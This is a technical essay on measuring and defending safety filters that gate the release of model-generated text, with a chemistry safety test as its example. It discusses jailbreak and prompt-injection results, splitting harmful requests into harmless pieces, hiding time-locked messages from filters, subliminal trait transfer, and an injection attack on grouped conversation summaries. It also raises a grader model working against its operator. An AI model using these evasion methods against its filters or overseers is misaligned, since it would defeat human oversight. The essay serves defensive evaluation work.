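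There is good evidence that subtle items are harder to detect. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on harms such as fraud and bullying, and found recall of 93.6 per cent on overt cases and 88.2 per cent on subtle ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unsafe advice is probably closer to the chemistry problem, because it can look entirely professional.

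Unrealistic items can even hide that a filter isn't reading the text it is supposed to judge. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a filter to check a model's answers. In the first set of training data, 98 per cent of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, and the filter learned to judge the user's question instead of the answer. They exposed this by testing the filter on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. It judged both answers correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Further training on about 106,000 corrective examples improved its overall benchmark performance and removed 38 per cent of its false alarms.

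Matched pairs would be particularly useful in the chemistry test, where nearly all the questions sound dangerous. The tester can pair each hazardous seed with a harmless reason about the same answer. Lenin and colleagues also warn that rules requiring a long run of suspicious text can do well on benchmarks while missing very short harmful answers, which are rare in most test sets. A grader's reason is only about thirty words long, so a filter's published score on full answers may be a poor guide to how it handles these reasons.

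The most realistic seeds are real hazards that reviewers found in earlier runs, with the details slightly changed. Past misses are especially valuable, and OpenAI included some in its test of the ChatGPT agent monitor, along with borderline cases. But a set containing only past misses is harder than normal traffic and will make recall look too low, so testers should report separate results for a representative set and a difficult one.

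### When the answer key is wrong

All these measurements depend on people having labelled the items correctly. Experts often disagree about what is hazardous, because one chemist may see a fact as textbook knowledge while another thinks it supplies a missing step. Researchers usually measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In the studies discussed here it ranges from about 0.7 to 0.8, which researchers generally consider good, although experts still disagree about many items at that level.

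*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these disputes can matter. Staff at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, labelled 600 answers to check whether an automated grader could tell when a model had given dangerous help. The grader disagreed with 84 of the labels. Reviewers relabelled those 84 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts and overturned 18, which reduced the grader's measured miss rate from 28.5 to 23.6 per cent. The grader had apparently missed all five dangerous answers from GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, but the reviewers decided that none of the five was dangerous.

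The relabelling covered only disagreements between the grader and the first labeller, so it could correct mistakes in the grader's favour but could not find answers that both had misjudged. A fairer procedure would also relabel a random sample of the items on which they agreed. The labellers were experts in attacking AI models, not in chemistry or biology, and may have overlooked some of the same technical details as the grader.

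Labelling mistakes also limit measurable recall. If 1 per cent of 3,000 items labelled hazardous are harmless, a perfect filter will pass those 30 and appear to have 99 per cent recall. Conversely, labelling hazardous items as harmless makes a good filter look too strict. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls among its test items labelled harmless. The detector correctly flagged it, but this counted as a false alarm.

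Labellers shouldn't see the filter's decision before they label an item, because they will tend to agree with it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used blind labelling for this reason when it checked a classifier of AI security incidents. Sidik and Rokach risk the same problem with their planned larger test, which will draw on their system's log of past block and allow decisions. Unless people relabel those entries, the reference labels will include the system's mistakes.

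When experts disagree about what is hazardous, the operator can report recall with and without the disputed items, so that readers can see how much the disagreement affects the result. For example, two chemists might agree that 360 reasons are hazardous, while only one of them considers another 80 hazardous. If the filter stops 356 of the first group and 48 of the second, its recall is 99 per cent on the agreed hazards and 92 per cent on all 440.

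### How well current filters and graders perform

Timm and colleagues provide one of the more useful recent measurements because they tested a grader on answers about weapons and cyberattacks and published the counts. The grader, which ran GPT-5.4-mini three times with different instructions, missed 58 of 246 dangerous answers. It did best on cyberattacks, missing 5 of 44, and worst on biology, missing 20 of 60. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers. They selected 400 of the 600 answers so that about half were ones the grader had flagged, and this kind of sampling can make a miss rate look too low. However, the grader was designed to recognise full compliance with a harmful request, and a release filter could use a lower threshold to miss fewer dangerous answers.

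*BioFirewall* (2026) asked five language models to screen stand-ins for toxins and found much larger differences between them. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 54 of 69, but also flagged 12 of 66 harmless items. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 11 of 29, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 2 of 43, Qwen3-next-80b caught 2 of 100 and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 1 of 100.

These figures leave out items on which a model gave no verdict. If Sonnet 5 received the same 100 toxin items as Haiku, it gave no verdict on 57 of them. A gate that blocked those 57 would therefore have stopped 59 of the 100, while one that let them through would have stopped two. The stricter gate would also have blocked about 37 of 100 harmless items. The operator has to decide how to treat refusals and errors before measuring anything, and the safe choice is to block the item and refer it to a person.

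Papers also define error rates differently. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a grader on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6 per cent, which it describes as missing one violation in ten. That rate is 26 misses out of all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The paper's precision figure implies that about 196 responses were harmful, so the grader missed about 13 per cent of them. The false alarm rate, reported as 3.7 per cent, is also about 13 per cent when calculated over only the harmless responses.

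Some graders' errors are mostly false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a grader checked against 500 human labels made 43 false alarms and three misses. All the false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the danger or suggest a safe alternative. A release filter might make the same mistake when a grader's reason explains why an answer was useless.

| Test | Hazardous items missed | Miss rate | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
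|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, grader | 58 of 246 | 24% | 8 of 354 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, grader | About 26 of 196 | 13% | About 10 of 74 |
| *BioFirewall*, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 15 of 69 | 22% | 12 of 66 |
| *BioFirewall*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 of 100 | 99% | 1 of 100 |
| Sidik and Rokach, Llama Guard 3 | 0 of 4 | 0% (up to 53%) | 0 of 3 |

Two industrial systems have recall in a similar range. *SITO* measured recall of 88.6 per cent on English text and a false alarm rate of 1.3 per cent. OpenAI reported that a reasoning model checking ChatGPT agent for dangerous biology caught 83.8 per cent of a deliberately difficult set labelled by biology experts, but didn't give the set's size. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a similar monitor for cyberattacks and gives scores for the model's own safety training, but doesn't give the monitor's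 recall.

None of these tests used the short reasons a grader writes, so they are only a rough guide. An operator who hasn't yet tested a filter should probably plan for it to miss between one in ten and one in five hazards, which would mean 40 to 80 leaks in the chemistry test. Anyone who claims that a filter catches 99 per cent of hazards should be able to show the items it was tested on.

### Why two filters are not twice as good

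Operators often stack filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If each of two filters misses 5 per cent of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.25 per cent, which is one of the 400 hazardous reasons. But if the second filter misses 60 per cent of what the first misses, both will miss 3 per cent, or 12 reasons. The second filter is still worth having, since the first alone would miss 20, but it catches only 8 of those instead of the 19 it would catch if the mistakes were unrelated.

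Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, ρ is about 0.58. The simple product is right only when ρ is zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards for language models without having measured whether the safeguards fail on different inputs. When they tested a stack of seven under deliberate attack, estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated how much got through. The estimates also put the refusal rate for harmless requests at 60 per cent, when the measured rate was 83 per cent.

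Two filters can miss the same hazards even if they share no design flaw, because some hazards are hard to recognise. Suppose one hazard in ten is subtle, and each filter independently misses 41 per cent of the subtle hazards and 1 per cent of the others. Each filter then misses 5 per cent of all hazards, but about 1.7 per cent get past both, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent found by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

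Using language models from different companies may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. There is little reason to expect their mistakes to be more varied on hazardous chemistry than on legal questions.

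At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, so a gate might work better if it blocked every item that any model flagged. But the false alarms would add up: if 15 filters each wrongly blocked 2 per cent of harmless items, and their false alarms were unrelated, together they would block about 26 per cent.

Some stacks increase the number of misses by design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight classifier screens everything, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags. This saves computing power and reduces false alarms, but a hazard gets through if either stage misses it. The monitor for ChatGPT agent works the same way. OpenAI measured the first stage's recall (0.960) on data resembling everyday use and the second's (0.838) on difficult cases. Multiplying the two gives a combined recall of about 80 per cent, but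 because they were measured on different material, the real figure could be higher or lower. Finding it would require a test of the whole system.

For any gate made of several filters, the tester should run every filter on the same labelled hazards and count the ones that get past all of them, rather than test each filter separately and multiply the miss rates. Multiplying needs far fewer items: if two filters each stop 59 out of 59 hazards, the upper limit on each filter's miss rate is 5 per cent, and multiplying gives 0.25 per cent. Demonstrating 0.25 per cent directly would take about 1,200 items.

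### When a result goes out of date

A filter's measured recall applies only to the kind of material it was tested on. Overall recall is an average across topics, so it changes when the mix of topics does. A filter with the FAR.AI grader's miss rates, 11 per cent for cyber hazards and 33 per cent for biological ones, would miss 22 per cent of hazards in a test split evenly between the two and 33 per cent in a test of biology alone.

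*SITO* found a false alarm rate of 4.3 per cent on original Ukrainian text, compared with 1.3 per cent on English, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. All seven Ukrainian false alarms were harmless texts that differed only slightly from harmful ones. Recall in individual categories also varied by up to 3.4 percentage points between repeated runs of the same service on the same English text.

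A newly tested model may write in a style that the filter handles badly, and a new grader may write longer reasons or quote more. The share of text blocked at a given threshold can change for similar reasons. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary instructions, and found that the rate didn't hold for other harmless text.

Small changes to how a filter is used can also affect how much it misses. After Llama Guard 3 mistook tool-call tags for violent crime, Sidik and Rokach made their system skip the filter for responses containing those tags. This removed the false alarm, but the filter no longer checks those responses, and their original test didn't cover them. A company that provides a filter as an online service could make similar changes without telling its customers, which is another reason to run a version that doesn't change inside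 the controlled environment.

### A test protocol

The people who build the test set should not have built the filter or be researchers waiting for the results. Two subject specialists label each item separately without seeing the filter's verdict. A third settles disagreements and rechecks a random sample of the items the first two agreed on. The representative part of the set should be a random sample of real output, with harmless items in their natural variety. Past misses, matched pairs and subtle hazards belong in a separate, difficult part.

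The team should choose the number of items and the pass mark before the first run. Requiring no misses in 299 hazards is simple and supports a claim of 99 per cent recall, but many good filters would fail. A filter that misses 0.3 per cent of hazards would pass only 41 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 hazards that permits four misses supports the same claim, and the same filter would pass it about 82 per cent of the time. The extra labelling is worthwhile if the gate will handle many studies.

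The test set has to stay inside the controlled environment, encrypted and separate from the filter's training data. Only the account that runs the test needs to read it. The filter's developers should receive counts by topic and difficulty, and the log should record every run, because developers who can test as often as they like will gradually fit the filter to the set. If an outside body holds a hash of the set, an auditor can later confirm that nobody removed the difficult items.

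Each test should send items through the entire gate with its real settings, including the human approver. Some events then call for a new test:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| Any release | Seeded items, and a random sample of what the gate passed |
| New classifier weights, threshold, instructions or word list | The whole set |
| New tested model or grader | The whole set, plus a newly labelled sample of the new output |
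| New topic or language | New items by specialists in it, before the first release |
| A leak, or a hazard found by chance | The whole set, plus new items resembling the one that got through |

Once the developers have seen an item that their filter missed, they will use it to improve the filter, as they should. The item then belongs in the training data, so the specialists need to write a replacement that the developers haven't seen.

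## What filters cannot guarantee

A filter that did well in testing can still fail against someone who shapes items to get past it. Suppose it stops all 299 hazardous items in a test, and someone then finds a kind of wording that it misses. If they use that wording every time, the filter will miss nearly everything they send. The measured miss rate was correct, but it covered only items that nobody had shaped to pass.

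### Adaptive attacks

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker targets a particular defence and adjusts each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent when a search program could adapt to them.

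A defence's test results also depend on how much effort went into the attack. *SecOPD* (2026) reports tests of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Simple adaptive attacks succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, but an attacking model trained against it succeeded 94 per cent of the time. A similar attacker succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the paper's own defence, so defences can improve. But a report that a defence was tested with adaptive attacks means little unless it includes how much effort the testers put into them.

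These defences protect chatbots and agents, but a release gate can also be attacked. In the chemistry test, the tested model's answers may contain text that steers the grader, and outsiders who write questions can influence those answers. The grader's output probably serves only to explain its scores, but repeated rewriting by the grader would have much the same effect as an attack, even though nobody intends harm.

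Operators should report both the filter's miss rate on ordinary output and how long it took skilled people to get a hazardous item through on purpose. They can also make it harder for submitters to adapt by limiting the number of attempts and not telling them which words caused a block.

### Constitutional Classifiers under sustained attack

Some of the best evidence on filters under attack comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, which other models then translate and rephrase. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can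 stop it partway through.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None succeeded, although they did extract some harmful information. One apparent success came from a software error that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

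The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

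Further testing showed that a classifier reading only the answer could miss content that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together. The final system first runs a *probe*, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The table counts attacks that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight questions.

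| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. That is a strong result, especially as the system used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's extra computing power. But one failure is too few to rank the systems confidently. If the final version were no better than the first one in the table, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one failure. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside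 the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A release gate is easier to defend in some ways, because it can allow only a handful of submissions, while a public chatbot receives hundreds of thousands, and it doesn't have to give attackers the instant grading that Anthropic's contestants had. But it must meet a stricter standard. A gate fails if it releases a single dangerous protocol, while the contests counted strategies that worked on most or all of the questions.

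The low refusal rates probably won't carry over either. Nearly all the text in the chemistry test concerns hazardous chemistry, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Harmless pieces that add up

Suppose four people each know one digit of a safe's combination, and a guard lets each reveal their digit because one digit can't open the safe. Someone who hears all four can open it, even though the guard applied the rule correctly every time.

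*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a user can ask a language model for harmless components in separate conversations and assemble them into something the model would have refused to provide. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, or get the model to explain that too.

They also argue that a filter can't reliably classify even a single text by its meaning. Suppose a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and the user can decode it. Any permitted text could then be an encoding of a forbidden one. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter must either block everything or risk letting forbidden content through.

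This proof covers every possible code, however unlikely, and assumes that the model can apply all of them without mistakes, which real models often can't do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two attacks that disguised the text reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that an operator can avoid much of the problem by permitting only outputs approved in advance, though this makes the model less useful. For example, an operator could permit only a score from 1 to 5.

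#### Measuring the leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested the combination argument. A small model broke a dangerous multiple-choice question into innocent-looking ones, put them to a larger model and used the replies to answer the original question. A safety classifier checked everything going in and out. If the small model's confidence in the correct answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the leak is

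p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25 to 90 per cent is a leak of about 1.15, and a rise from 25 to 50 per cent is a leak of about 0.35.

On biology questions, the more successful of two small models obtained an average leak of 0.95 with this method, compared with 0.43 with a standard jailbreaking method, and it set off the classifier about a third as often. Its advantage on chemistry questions was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that information gets past the filter, but not how much danger this adds, because answering multiple-choice questions correctly takes far less than making a weapon.

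The 2024 paper also proves that if each reply leaks at most ε on average, and the replies are independent in the relevant sense, then k replies leak at most kε in total. If an operator wanted the 20,000 written reasons in the chemistry test to leak no more than 0.1 in total about one dangerous question, each reason could leak only 0.000005. The paper's example of a safe mechanism stays within its limit by withholding replies at random. If the worst reason could leak 1, the mechanism would release about one reason in 200,000, so the operator would probably release none of the 20,000.

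That is a worst case, because most reasons have nothing to do with any particular dangerous question. The calculation also requires a list of dangerous questions and an estimate of what attackers already know, and nobody has either. But the underlying problem still applies to a release gate, because filters usually judge reasons one at a time, while a reader receives them all together, along with everything from earlier studies. At least one specialist should therefore read all the reasons on each topic together and try to reconstruct a protocol from them.

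### Messages that no efficient filter can find

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result using cryptography. For any language model, there is an altered version and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the altered model's harmful outputs from the original model's ordinary ones. This is true even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

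The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solution is the remainder when 2 is squared ten times in a row and the result is divided by 77. Someone who knows only 77 has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use this to reduce the calculation to 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers too large for anyone to factor and require so many squarings that a filter would run out of time.

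Language models choose their words partly at random. The altered model replaces those random choices with a locked message that looks random, so its text reads just like the original model's. To find the message, a filter would have to work out which random choices produced the text and then solve the puzzle that locks the message.

The result depends on the assumption that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe, and on a definition of harm in which an innocent-looking text is harmful because of the message locked inside it. The theorem shows that some models would defeat every efficient filter, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. It also doesn't make obvious hazards harder to find. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is easy wherever harm is easy to recognise, and a copied list of reagents and temperatures is fairly easy to recognise.

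For a release gate, this matters if somebody has tampered with the grader or the grader is working against the operator, and a recipient knows how to extract the message. Human reviewers wouldn't notice the message either, because the visible text is harmless. The only dependable protection is to limit how much information the output can carry, and 12 megabytes of written reasons could carry a great deal. Having a trusted model rewrite each reason would probably destroy a simple hidden message. But in the related case of filters that edit prompts, Ball and colleagues prove that if a hidden mark can survive the permitted edits, harmful instructions can too.

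### Traits that survive the filtering of training data

A third argument applies only when someone trains a model on the released data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats as well.

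Filtering by content doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing its preferences to students trained on its output. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and the researchers removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students still became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, with an increase of 19 percentage points for dolphins. When the sentences expressed the opposite preference, the increase was still 18 points.

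The effect isn't universal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding but found almost no effect in Ministral, one of the three model families it tested. Most of the evidence concerns teachers and students that started as the same model, and results are mixed when they started as different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

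Human readers can still see the scores, since people don't acquire a model's habits by reading them. The experiments concern preferences and behaviour, and they don't show that a chemical protocol could pass from one model to another this way. The danger is that a developer might train a model on text from another model whose safeguards are off, and the trained model might pick up the other's willingness to help with anything.

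A narrow format may not prevent this. In the replication, the effect grew stronger when the teacher had fewer possible numbers to choose from, so a list of scores isn't necessarily safer training data than text. The operator should label each release with the model that produced it and forbid training on the data. A developer who trains on it anyway should test the source model for unwanted behaviour, because inspecting the data isn't enough.

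### An attack on grouped summaries

Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising groups of private conversations, but nobody was trying to make it leak during that audit. Annamalai and colleagues later tried to do so, using their own copy of the system.

The attacker knows a few facts about a person and wants to learn what illness they have. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the person's own. These bring the group up to the minimum size, and instructions hidden in them lead the summarising model to reveal the illness.

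In each of 100 trials, Annamalai and colleagues mixed one invented medical conversation with 1,000 real ones on other subjects. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the best version of the attack identified the illness 39 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for guesses based on those facts alone. A more cautious attacker, which answered only when a summary clearly matched the patient, named an illness for 17 per cent of patients and was right every time. With Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered for 65 per cent and was almost always right.

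In a further test, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 group descriptions. Clio's last layer of protection, an automated auditor, flagged none of those descriptions. It gave more than half of them its best privacy rating, partly because they contained no names or addresses.

The attack gets much harder as the system handles more conversations. When Claude models ran the system, the attack succeeded for only 2 per cent of patients with 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling period only after the study, takes a random sample from a very large number of conversations and has staff review the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in a study, or someone the researcher knows, could learn its design in advance. They also built a version of the attack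 whose summaries look like harmless requests for help with a paper.

Anthropic is probably right about its own pilot, but a safety test is much smaller. If outsiders can submit questions to the chemistry test, they could fill a group with questions designed to bring out one dangerous answer, so the operator should control who contributes material.

### What mathematics can guarantee

Some guarantees hold no matter how clever the attacker is, but they limit how much an output depends on the secret material and don't ensure that the output is harmless.

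#### Non-interference

The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *non-interference* in 1982. In its simplest form, it requires that changing the secret never changes the output. If p is the public input and s and s′ are any two possible secrets, then

output(p, s) = output(p, s′)

A program can report how many questions the chemistry test contained without breaking this rule, because the total is 20,000 whatever the model answered. Reporting the average score does break it, because the average depends on the answers. Any informative test result must break the rule, because it reveals something about the secret answers to outsiders.

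The definition also covers only the outputs someone thought to include. A program could satisfy the definition and still leak information through its running time, one of the covert channels Lampson described.

#### Controlled exceptions

Engineers therefore allow specific exceptions, a practice called *declassification*. For example, the operator might allow only the average score to leave. Any two sets of answers with the same average must then produce the same output.

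Suppose one set of answers scores 2 and 4, and another scores 3 and 3. Both average 3, so a program that reports only the average gives the same output for both. A program that also reports the highest score would give 4 for the first set and 3 for the second, which breaks the rule that only the average may be revealed. For a short program, a programmer can often prove that no extra information gets out.

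The proof takes the operator's exception as given. If the operator declares that the written reasons may leave the environment, a program can follow the rule perfectly and still release a reason that contains a complete protocol. A narrower exception, such as "the harmless part of each reason", does not solve this problem, because somebody still needs a filter to decide which part is harmless.

#### Differential privacy

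*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and M is a program that adds random noise to its results. For every set of possible results S, the program must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose the gate publishes the number of answers that scored 5 and adds noise with ε set to 0.5. The published number will typically be off by about 2, which hardly matters if the true count is 5,000. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular answer had scored 5 could become at most 62 per cent sure from the result. Each further release weakens the protection. Ten such releases have a combined ε of 5, which would allow the same person to become more than 99 per cent sure.

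Exact figures can reveal what a filter is meant to hide. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. Even if the system hides the last category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania, a system like Clio that provides differential privacy. With Claude models and ε set to 25, the cautious attacker was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The noise helped because it sometimes put the wrong illness in a summary. But the formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that setting, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. Stronger privacy settings would protect people better but make the summaries less useful, and Urania's developers report a substantial loss of quality even at weak settings.

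#### Why these guarantees don't cover dangerous text

A program that ignores its input and always prints the same recipe for a nerve agent satisfies non-interference, because its output never changes. It also satisfies differential privacy with ε equal to zero, because no record affects the result. Both guarantees concern where information came from, not what a reader could do with it.

Differential privacy is also a poor fit for safety tests because it masks each answer's contribution to a summary, not dangerous content that many answers share. If hundreds of answers contain the same dangerous step, removing one barely changes the summary, so the summary can include the step without breaking the guarantee. The added noise may also hide a single exceptionally dangerous answer.

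These methods are still useful for numbers. An operator could prove that a program releases only the count at each score, and add noise if outsiders might otherwise work out the score for a particular question. But no comparable proof exists for the 20,000 written reasons, because "dangerous to someone with this knowledge" has no mathematical definition that a program could check them against.

### Whether an imperfect filter is good enough

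An operator might reply that a guarantee is unnecessary, because an imperfect filter may reduce the risk to an acceptable level if the output is narrow, the volume is small and the recipients are vetted.

Imperfect filters are largely good enough for narrow output such as a list of scores, but the format provides most of the protection. A list of scores leaves far less room for hidden messages than text does, and a score can't accidentally reproduce a passage from a protocol. A filter that reads for meaning has almost nothing to check in such a list, so this example provides little evidence about whether imperfect filters are good enough for text.

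Releasing only a small number of reasons reduces the risk of a leak less than it might seem. Suppose the operator releases 200 reasons chosen at random, of which about four are hazardous. If the filter misses 15 per cent of hazards, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one hazardous reason gets through. As well as using the filter, the operator could have two chemists each read all 200, which would take each of them under two hours. If each independently overlooks one hazard in five, the chance of a leak falls to about 2 per cent.

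But outsiders mostly want the reasons for the highest scores, which are more often hazardous. If 80 of the 200 reasons are hazardous, the same filter and two chemists would leave a 38 per cent chance of at least one leak. Small releases also add up, because ten studies that each release 200 reasons release 2,000 in total. The operator needs to keep a running record by topic and check each new release against it.

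Vetting recipients limits what happens after a leak. If ten people receive the reasons and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing or sharing them, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the material spreads further. Combined with the 38 per cent chance of a leak, this gives about a 7 per cent chance that material leaks and then spreads. But the best-qualified recipients are specialists, who are also most able to combine harmless-looking fragments, so vetting has to establish that they are trustworthy as well as competent.

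Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three research groups met most of these conditions, and the privacy specialists who tested the results identified no users. But before that test, staff altered or removed some descriptions that had passed the automated checks, so the result is evidence for filters combined with careful human review. Anthropic also published the grouped data from all three studies. Vetting cannot protect data that anyone can download, so an operator who may eventually publish should apply the public standard from the start.

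How much risk is acceptable depends on what might leak. A 7 per cent chance of releasing a slightly improved version of a textbook method may be reasonable if the explanations would expose a serious flaw in the grading. The same chance of releasing a missing step in making a pandemic pathogen would be far too high. In that case the operator should release only the scores and bring the specialists into the controlled environment to read the explanations.
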